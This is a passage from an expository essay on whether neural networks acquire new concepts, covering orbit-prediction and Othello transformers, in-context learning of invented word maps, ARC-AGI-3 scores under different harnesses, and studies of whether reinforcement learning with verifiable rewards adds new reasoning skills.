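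The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from their past ones. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position in systems it had not been trained on. The researchers compared it with a simple rule that predicts each planet will stay where it is. The transformer's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the rule's one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

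The researchers used a test they call an inductive bias probe to find out what the transformer had learned besides prediction. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise from limited data in some ways rather than others. For the probe, the researchers trained the network further on many small, artificial tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the world, and checked how the network generalised.

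A simpler example in the study is a walker on a line of five positions who starts at the first. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at the second position. Suppose the network learns from a few examples that sequences ending there have the label 1. If it keeps track of position, it should give the same label to other sequences that end there. One score measures how often the network gives the same answer for sequences that end at the same position, and the other measures how often it gives different answers for sequences that don't. For both, 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The transformer's predicted moves were always legal, but it scored only 0.48 and 0.68. An older type of network, the LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

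The state of an orbit consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities. The researchers trained 100 copies of the transformer, each on 100 examples of a different simple function of the state. They compared the copies with an "oracle", a model that received the true state directly. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

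The researchers also trained the transformer to predict the force itself. They then used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, to summarise its answers. In five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, including

force ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)).

None resembled Newton's law. When the researchers gave the program the oracle's predictions, it found the correct law in all five samples.

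The results show that the force predictions were bad, but the strange formulas are weak evidence that the network had learned five separate laws. The program that produced the formulas could use only addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals, so it had to fit any errors in the predictions with those. All five samples came from the predictions of the same trained network, and a program fitting poor predictions may well return a different formula for each sample.

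The task also had a problem, because the training data contained almost no information about the planet's mass. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but its path around a much heavier star hardly does. To reduce this problem, the researchers supplied two true force values for each test orbit. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it still failed to recover Newton's law.

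The researchers also gave language models from 2025 the path of a planet and ten force values, without saying what the values were. Most of the predictions were poor, although Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data. The test was small, and stronger models have since replaced the ones it used.

### What the Othello results add

Vafa and colleagues repeated the probe with Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs. They trained a transformer to predict the next move from the moves so far, and 99.9 percent of its top predictions were legal. They then trained it on three new tasks that depend on the state of the board, such as judging which colour has more discs. The table compares its results with those of a transformer that had no earlier training on Othello.

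| Measure | No earlier training | Earlier training on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: same board, same answer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Probe: different board, different answer | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Which colour has more discs | 75% correct | 96% correct |
| Whether black has more discs in the top half | 86% correct | 97% correct |
| Whether black has more discs on the edge | 97% correct | 99.6% correct |

Earlier training did not improve the first probe score and lowered the second, but it clearly helped with the new tasks. Prazdny's networks lacked this kind of transfer. All three tasks concern the board, however, so we can't rule out that the earlier training would have helped with unrelated tasks too. Across types of network, those with better probe scores tended to do better on the new tasks.

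A plausible explanation for the low second score is that the networks learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict the next move. Two different boards can allow exactly the same next moves, and the transformer was more likely to confuse two such boards than two with different legal moves. When the researchers trained another type of network to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

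### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed much of the orbit result to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, with random starting weights, so before training the network represented neighbouring intervals as no more alike than distant ones. Liu and colleagues examined the trained transformer with a linear probe, which estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of a network's internal values. The probe accounted for 86 percent of the variation in position. The network had learned a rough map of space, but a circular orbit appeared in it as a blurred cloud. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

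Liu and colleagues trained new transformers with coordinates given as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training prevented this. With suitable settings, these networks predicted orbits better than networks that used intervals.

The networks still didn't represent the force accurately when they received a long history of positions, so Liu and colleagues varied how many past positions the network could use.

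| Past positions available | Probe accuracy for the force (R²) | Probe accuracy for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

(R² is the share of variation that the probe accounts for.) With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse to the path and continue it, as Kepler did. With only two, it can't fit an ellipse well, but it can use

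next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 at a speed of 1, with a time step of 0.2. It is now at (1, 0), and one step ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull gives an acceleration of (−1, 0), which moves the prediction to (0.980, 0.199), matching the true position to three decimal places. A network given only two positions would therefore predict the next one better if it calculated the acceleration.

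The experiment shows that an ordinary transformer can represent a close approximation of Newton's force without any physics in its design. But the researchers chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's equation needs only two. The sun's mass was the same in every orbit, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. A linear probe can show that the network contains information about the force, but not whether it would use that information on a new task, which the original study tested.

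The networks given the longer history predicted the orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Selecting networks for accuracy would therefore have favoured Kepler's description over Newton's.

### Why one network found the rule

A memorised table of sums could not answer unseen pairs, which were most of the pairs on the 113-hour clock. Nor could the network estimate the missing sums by extending or smoothing the known ones, as it could with positions in an orbit. Weight decay favoured the trigonometric rule because it fitted the training pairs with smaller weights than a table did. The orbit transformer could succeed without Newton's law because the test orbits came from the same range as the training orbits and the earlier positions contained enough information to continue each path. Training on twenty billion symbols did not change this.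 When Liu and colleagues removed most of the earlier positions, calculating the force became the better method, and their network learned to represent the force.

Nanda and colleagues tested their network on the task it had learned, while Vafa and colleagues tested theirs on new tasks. The orbit transformer also did extremely well on its original task. The addition network has learned a concept in one important respect, because it groups cases by a rule and gets new sums right. But it has inputs for only 113 numbers, so it would fail Prazdny's test, which was to carry a rule over to a larger version of the same problem. Nanda and colleagues trained another network from scratch for a clock of another size.

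## Language models that learn new rules from their context

The networks in the last section learned by changing their weights, but a language model can also pick up a rule while its weights stay the same. If a text shows 3 becoming 7 and 5 becoming 11, a good model will turn 8 into 17, because doubling and adding one fits both examples. Researchers call this in-context learning, a change in a language model's behaviour caused by the text it is reading.

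The text affects the model's output by changing its internal representations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. It revises these lists layer by layer, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The weights determine how the mixing works, but the result also depends on the text. "Strawberry" is therefore represented differently in a text about fruit than in an announcement of a product with that name.

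Learning from context fits neither definition neatly. It isn't parametric learning, because no parameter changes, and the network's wiring doesn't change either. But the text can change how the model's internal states relate to one another, and if we describe the model by those states, it may gain a link or a category. The slot-based agent of Smith and colleagues raised a similar problem, but it stored what it learned in a table of counts, whereas a language model doesn't store what it has just read in its weights.

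Often the context only helps a model find concepts it already has. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the open-weight model Llama 3 70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. It was right 79.5 percent of the time after one example of the task and 89.5 percent after 24. The researchers also tried a misleading example, which paired a description with an arbitrary symbol. When this was the only example, the model copied the symbol. As correct examples for other words were added, it went back to the ordinary word it had learned in training.

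### Familiar words on an invented grid

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether context can also give words relations they never had in training. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple" and "bird", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. A program took a random walk on the grid, moving to a neighbouring square at each step, and wrote down the word on each square it visited. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B only this list. To continue it correctly, the model had to name a neighbour of the last word.

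The researchers averaged each word's representation over the latest 50 words of the walk and plotted the averages using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. As the walk got longer, the 16 points came to form the grid. In another version, the words lay on a ring and the model read random pairs of neighbours. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in the model's sixth layer, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, as they were on the invented ring.

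Plots of this kind can mislead, so the researchers also measured how well the representations matched the layout. They used a quantity called the Dirichlet energy:

energy = sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all pairs of neighbours i and j,

where hᵢ is the representation of word i and ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ is the distance between two representations. Suppose four words form a ring in the order apple, car, bird, water, and their representations lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. If they go round the square in that order, each pair of neighbours is 1 apart and the energy is 4. If "car" and "bird" swap corners, two of the four pairs lie on diagonals, with a squared distance of 2, and the energy rises to 6.

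If every word had the same representation, the energy would be zero, but the representations would be useless as a map. The energy never reached zero, and the results were similar, though noisier, when the researchers rescaled the representations to rule out this case.

The model's score was the total probability it gave to the true neighbours of the last word. As the context grew, the energy fell to its minimum. The score rose slowly at first, then suddenly began to rise much faster shortly after the energy reached that minimum. With larger grids, this change came after a longer context.

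Park and colleagues suggest that the model in effect minimises the energy as it reads. Their measurements are consistent with this but don't prove it, since any process that produced a good map would lower the energy. They suggest comparing the sudden change to percolation, in which separate clusters join into one large cluster once there are enough links. Until then, the lowest-energy arrangement can keep the clusters apart without showing the layout inside them. They call the comparison loose because their grids were small. It also suits the ring better than the grid, because the grid's links come from a single walk and so are always connected.

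If the last word has appeared before, a model could also answer correctly by copying the word that followed it. On a ring of 50 words, the chance that a given word has appeared among 50 random ones is 1 − (49/50)⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. Neither this formula nor one that requires two appearances matched the model's scores on the 50-word ring or a 25-word grid. This rules out perfect copying after one or two appearances, but the model could still have been copying less reliably. On hexagonal grids, the model generally did worse than the copying formulas predict.

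The researchers also moved the current word's representation to another word's place on the map, then checked what the model predicted next. On the ring, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the other word 61 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent without the shift. Shifting three components instead of two raised the figure to 77 percent. The map therefore affects the predictions but doesn't fully account for them.

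In a final test, the researchers shuffled the days of the week into a new ring. The first two principal components of the model's representations still showed the ordinary week, while the third and fourth showed the new ring. The model's predictions followed the ordinary order at first, then the new one once it had enough context. So the model added a second set of relations without erasing the first. Like the sailor who connects pressure with storms, it had gained new links between familiar words but not a new variable.

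### A map that the models hardly use

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether such a map helps with other tasks. They used four open-weight models: Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The layouts were grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. The models generally formed representations that matched these layouts, as Llama had.

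In the first experiment, the researchers varied where the walk appeared in the conversation. They put it either at the start of the model's own reply, where the model only had to continue it, or in the user's message, so that the model had to give the next word in its answer, a few formatting tokens later. The models reliably named a valid neighbour when the walk was in their own reply but struggled when it was in the user's message, even though their representations matched the layout about equally well in both cases. Lepori and colleagues call such representations inert, because the information is present but the model doesn't use it in its answer.

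In the second experiment, the models had to use the map for a new task. After the walk, they received examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it, and had to apply the rule to another word. On the 4-by-4 grid, they got about 40 percent right, whether the rule moved one square down or two.

This is close to what guessing would achieve. For the one-square rule, choosing at random among the neighbours seen in the walk would score 33.3 percent. That doesn't work for the two-square rule, but a model could rule out the words already used. The six examples and the question use 13 of the 16 words, and no word has two partners, so the answer must be one of the remaining three. Guessing among those would also be right a third of the time.

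Some models scored above 75 percent on the 4-by-4 grid when the researchers listed the coordinates of every word in the prompt, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. The representations of the same words also matched the grid less well in the examples that followed the walk than in the walk itself. Longer walks did not help, and neither did showing the models completed versions of the task first.

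Lepori and colleagues then tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. These models did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids, although most of them could continue a walk on a grid well. When given the coordinates, both Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly. Cutting the written reasoning to a minimum usually made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse, but turning it off sometimes made Gemini 2.5 Flash much better.

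All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The experiments still show that a representation can match the structure of a task without helping the model on a related task. The planetary-orbit study reached a similar conclusion about networks that had learned by changing their weights.

### Games without instructions

Newer models have taken a harder test of learning from context, ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but it is not told what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win. It has to find out by acting, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones in harder puzzles. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for tests run by the organisers, and 55 private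 ones for a competition.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people playing for the first time:

level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)².

Scoring counts only the agent's actions in the game, not its reasoning between them. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level scores 25 percent on it, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 percent. Later levels have more weight in the game's score. If a game had two levels and the second counted double, an agent that matched the baseline on the first and took twice as many actions on the second would score (100 + 2 × 25)/3, or 50 percent. Under the rules in the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an agent that beats the baseline can score up to 115 percent on a single level.

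The human baseline is demanding. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines it as the median number of actions among players who completed the level. When the benchmark launched, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described it as the result of the second-best of ten players. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games.

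At first, leading models scored almost nothing. ARC Prize examined 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* summarises the failures. The models noticed individual effects but did not combine them into a working model of the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 had noted by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container before dipping it. In another, GPT-5.5 mistook an unfamiliar game for Breakout and wasted its moves following the wrong rules.

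Scores then rose quickly. The May figures come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the July figures from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the latest from Faisal (2026), whose *ARC Prize 2026* covers results that the foundation released on 4 December.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
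| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| By early December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| By early December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| By early December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

(The figure for Fable 5.2 is slightly higher than the 79 percent that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in November.)

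The two setups differ in the harness, the software around the model. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, the model selects which notes to carry forward during a game. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long conversations.

### One set of weights, two scores

GPT-6 Astra has the same weights in both setups, so its weights alone can't explain the 37-point difference. ARC Prize ran it at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

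| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard setup, which lost the record of earlier moves, Astra generally did better when it reasoned more before each move, but not enough to make up for that loss. In the adapted setup, the amount of reasoning made hardly any difference, and Astra with reasoning turned off beat the best standard result by 34 points.

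OpenAI had found the cause of a similar gap in July. The standard setup at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. Sol still had access to past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long histories instead of cutting them off, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

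These results suggest that most of what a model learns about a particular game is in the accumulated record, which includes its observations, notes and reasoning. They don't show which part of the record matters most, because OpenAI gave scores only for both changes together. Astra scored 96.7 percent with reasoning turned off, when there should have been little hidden reasoning to keep, which suggests that hidden reasoning was not essential for that model.

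How much a model can learn from the record still depends on its weights. Sol scored 38.3 percent on the public games when its reasoning was kept and its history summarised, while Astra scored about 99 percent on the semi-private games in a comparable setup. The semi-private games were probably no easier, because Sol scored lower on them than on the public games in the standard setup. The difference between the two models' scores therefore comes largely from training.

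ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game in its notes, with symbols for the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the order of planned moves. In a separate test, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. These additions are structural learning in the plain sense, but they were in files and notes outside the network.

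Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a setup around this method. The language model decides what the objects are, writes the rules of the game as a program, tests the program against past moves and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games with this setup, compared with 13.3 percent in the standard one. The higher score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers reran any game with a score below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Even so, the weights hadn't changed, and most of the improvement must have come from writing down and testing an explicit model. Lepori and colleagues saw a similar contrast on a small scale, when models that could hardly use an inferred grid did well with a written list of its coordinates.

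People can also put their own knowledge into a setup. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a game for which researchers had built a special harness, and zero on an unfamiliar game. The adapted setup for Astra consists of general settings for long conversations and did well on games that its developers couldn't see, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

Training on similar puzzles may explain part of the rise in scores. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored lower than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. According to The Decoder, Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that kind of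 game, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

If Ning is right, the model resembles the trained people in the rotation experiment, who only needed to find the angle. Training may give a model the general structure of puzzle games, so it only has to learn the rules of a particular game from the context. The games use basic ideas such as objects and movement, with fixed rules and definite goals, so a model can describe each new rule in terms it already has. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore strong evidence that models can quickly learn new combinations of familiar ideas, but weaker evidence that they can acquire a concept unlike any in their training.

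### What is lost when the context ends

The map of the grid exists only while the model is processing the text. The conversation doesn't change the weights, so a new conversation about the same grid starts without the map. In the terms used for Fodor's argument, the rule was expressible all along but only temporarily available.

Text can outlast the conversation if somebody saves it. A model that rereads its notes on a game has to rebuild its working state from them, and anything it didn't write down is lost. Sol lost its plans this way after every move. Summaries lose less, but whoever writes them has to guess which details will matter later.

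Astra wrote a new set of tools for each game, whereas DreamCoder kept its library from one task to the next. A developer could save Astra's tools for the next game, or train the model further to move what it learned into its weights. Without one of these steps, a model that has just beaten a game will have to discover the game's rules again the next time it plays.

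## Whether reinforcement learning adds skills to a language model

A developer can train a model on its own answers to make permanent some of what it works out. In mathematics and programming, the usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program checks each one, for instance by comparing the final number with the right one or by running code on tests. Training then makes the correct answers more probable and the incorrect ones less probable. RLVR often starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text.

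A common version, GRPO, compares answers to the same problem. A correct answer has a reward of 1 and an incorrect one a reward of 0, and each answer gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to repeat answers with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat those with a negative one. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

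The model therefore has to produce a correct answer by itself before GRPO can reinforce it. Some researchers conclude that this training only raises the probability of methods the model already had. Others think it can build new methods out of old ones. Either way, the training changes only the weights, so at that level it is parametric learning. The dispute is over whether the model gains a reusable procedure that it didn't have before.

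### Counting attempts

A higher score on one attempt doesn't show which side is right, because the model may have solved the same problems before, only rarely. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, the expected value is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model has a 1 percent chance of solving each problem. After training, it solves half of them 90 percent of the time and never solves the rest.

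| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 45% |
| 16 | 15% | 50% |
| 64 | 47% | 50% |
| 256 | 92% | 50% |

The base model overtakes the trained one at 69 attempts. The trained model is far better for someone who needs one good answer and can't check it, but it can no longer solve half of the problems that the base model could occasionally solve.

### The case for sharpening

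Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The mathematics models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The largest number of attempts per problem (k) was between 128 and 1,024, depending on the test. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as k grew, the base models caught up and then passed them. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

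In a separate experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it at several stages.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
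| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A few results favored the trained model. With Reinforce++, one of the six training algorithms tested, it scored 0.5 to 0.6 points higher than the base model at 256 attempts on all three sets of problems.

The two models also solved mostly the same problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved. In a test on only two problems, Yue and colleagues measured how well the base model predicted the trained model's solutions, and found that they looked like solutions the base model would tend to write itself.

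They concluded that models trained with reinforcement learning can solve only problems that their base models could already solve given enough attempts. They did not think this limit applied to all training, because when a small model learned from solutions written by a stronger one, its whole pass@k curve rose above the base model's.

Other studies have looked at how training changes the way models reach their answers. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, sorted models' solutions into types, such as those that check each step and those that check only at the end. They measured how well each type worked by giving the models the opening of a solution and letting them finish it. After training, the models used the more successful types more often, but the success rate of a given type often barely changed.

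Some of the improvement is in formatting rather than reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that brief training mainly taught a small Qwen model to format its answers properly, and that longer training modestly improved its reasoning. The study also identified 29 school-level problems that the base model got wrong with its most probable answer and the trained model got right. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. But its average success rate on them was already 23.5 percent per attempt, so these problems were a poor test of whether training adds new skills.

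### Gains that the average hides

A small fall in pass@256 can result from larger gains and losses that nearly cancel out. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) counted the problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model could solve only before or only after training. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, with up to 256 attempts per problem, the model gained 5.4 percent of the problems and lost 6.3 percent under standard training. With a modified method, which favours weight settings where small changes do little harm, it gained 6.3 percent and lost 2.8 percent.

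Chance accounts for some of these changes. A problem that both models solve once in 256 attempts on average has a 23 percent chance of looking newly solved and the same chance of looking lost. The net loss under standard training is also small, at 0.9 points of the average. Three of the five benchmarks have 30 problems each, so if all five count equally, a single problem on one of those three is worth 0.67 points.

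Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain why the losses occur. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its expected pass@256 on that problem is already almost 100 percent. Further training on the problem can't raise that figure, but it continues to shift the model towards its most frequent solutions and away from rare ones that other problems may require. In their experiment, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised the average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3 to 37.7 percent and lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number stopped being solvable.

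Training only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO learns nothing from such problems, but this training used a different rule, which makes every wrong answer less likely even when there is no right one to compare it with. That pushes the model towards answers it seldom gives. This may help it find rare solutions it could already produce, so a higher pass@256 isn't proof that the model learned a new method.

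The order of the problems also matters. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that standard training left pass@256 slightly below the base model's on average, while a curriculum designed around the limit of what the model could solve raised it above the base model's. So the usual training method is at least partly responsible for the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed.

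### Long chains of steps

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that sharpening can produce new abilities. If a solution has M steps, and each succeeds independently with probability s, the whole succeeds with probability sᴹ. A modest improvement in each step therefore greatly increases the chance that a long solution succeeds.

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
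|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 0.1% | 0.00000002% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 74% | 37% |

A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time would need more than three billion attempts for an even chance of completing the 100-step solution once, while a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would need two. It would be odd to say that the first model could already solve the problem.

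To test the argument, the researchers used four invented systems of algebra that couldn't have appeared in the models' earlier training. In one, each object is a row of three letters, and combining two objects adds the alphabet positions of the letters in matching places, counting A as 0 and returning to A after Z. For example, A,C,Z combined with B,B,C gives B,D,B. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on problems with a single operation, then tested them on problems with two to five.

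Before training, a model had failed some problems in all 128 attempts. After training, it could solve 22.6 percent of these at least one time in eight, and its average success rate on that group was about 60 percent. A model's success rate on a whole problem closely followed the product of its success rates on the separate steps, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96. Llama and Gemma made gains but got worse at some operations they had already mastered.

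An average of 60 percent is far too high to be luck, but 128 failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. In the paper's own example, a model performs each of five steps correctly 30 percent of the time, so it has a 0.24 percent chance of solving the whole problem. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 27 percent in 128 attempts and 92 percent in 1,024. The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent and final, but a model that notices an error can go back and correct it.

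Yue and colleagues could accept all of this and still call it sharpening, since no individual step is new. But the argument does establish that sharpening alone can make a practically impossible task routine.

### Learning to combine skills

A stronger claim is that training can teach a model to combine skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with functions that change strings of letters, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. Suppose f reverses a string and g repeats its last letter. Applying f to "abc" gives "cba", and applying g to that gives "cbaa". The model first learned the functions separately. Reinforcement learning on combinations then taught it to handle combinations it hadn't seen, including ones with more functions than any in training. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training to predict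 the next token on the same data had none of these effects.

In a blog post about the experiments, Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on the separate functions alone did not teach the model to combine them. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose models trained on single operations and improved on longer problems. One possible explanation is that Wang's models could already work through a long expression one operation at a time, and failed only because they made too many mistakes in the individual steps.

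Two later studies found that reinforcement learning doesn't by itself teach a model to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems with three to five linked parts improved substantially if they had earlier seen worked examples with two parts. Without those examples they didn't improve at all, although they could do each part. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand had models write small programs for coloured grids, and likewise found that the ability to combine operations came from worked examples. Reinforcement learning preserved that ability but didn't let the models combine operations more deeply.

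Training on combined problems helps larger models with ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) made two-part problems by feeding the answer to one problem into the next. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these got 69.4 percent of three-part problems right, compared with 40.3 percent after training on single problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

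Combining skills has limits, however. The mathematics benchmark *OMEGA* (2025) includes problems that need a different kind of strategy from the training problems, and accuracy on these stayed near zero in most cases. Training on two skills, finding greatest common divisors and finding polynomial roots, did not improve accuracy on problems that needed both.

### A case where every step can be checked

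In all these studies, nobody knows exactly what the model learned in its base training. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoids this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on an artificial language. The language has 20 letters and rules for expanding a letter into a longer string or contracting the string back. For example, if "b" can expand to "dff", then "dff" can contract to "b". The model was trained on long chains of these moves, where each move applies one rule once.

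The researchers then gave the model long strings to reduce to a single letter. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so a false step in the middle didn't lower it if the answer was right. The model could write only 256 tokens, too few for the rule-by-rule solution to the harder problems, so it needed a shortcut to solve them.

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts. Because the researchers knew all the rules, they could check how it solved them. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", the string "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The trained model went straight from "bae" to "a", a valid move that had never appeared as a single step in its base training. Such combined moves began to spread after about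 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered the ordinary ones by about round 12,500. By the end, most of the combined moves the model made were ones it had already used earlier in training.

The model improved faster at first with a simpler method, which trains it to imitate its own correct solutions, but then stalled. This method also teaches the model any false steps in those solutions. Suppose a false shortcut appears in one of four successful attempts and in three of four failed ones. Imitation reinforces the shortcut because it appears in a successful attempt. GRPO also uses the failed attempts, so on balance it makes the shortcut rarer.

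The model developed combined moves reliably when its base training contained runs of consecutive contractions, but not when contractions were common yet scattered among other moves. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in full-sized language models. Long training on a varied set of tasks let a model solve some problems that its base model failed however many attempts it was allowed, and the gains depended strongly on how competent the base model already was at the task.

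Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen3-4B, a general language model, on simplifying logical circuits. They tested it on four levels of problem too long for the step-by-step method, with 40 problems at each level. The trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts, while its starting version rarely solved any in 1,024. The trained model also learned to simplify "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X, which works because "Y exclusive-or Y" is always false. Training had never shown or required this shortcut, yet the model used it in seven of nine circuits, and a memorised string would not have transferred in this way.

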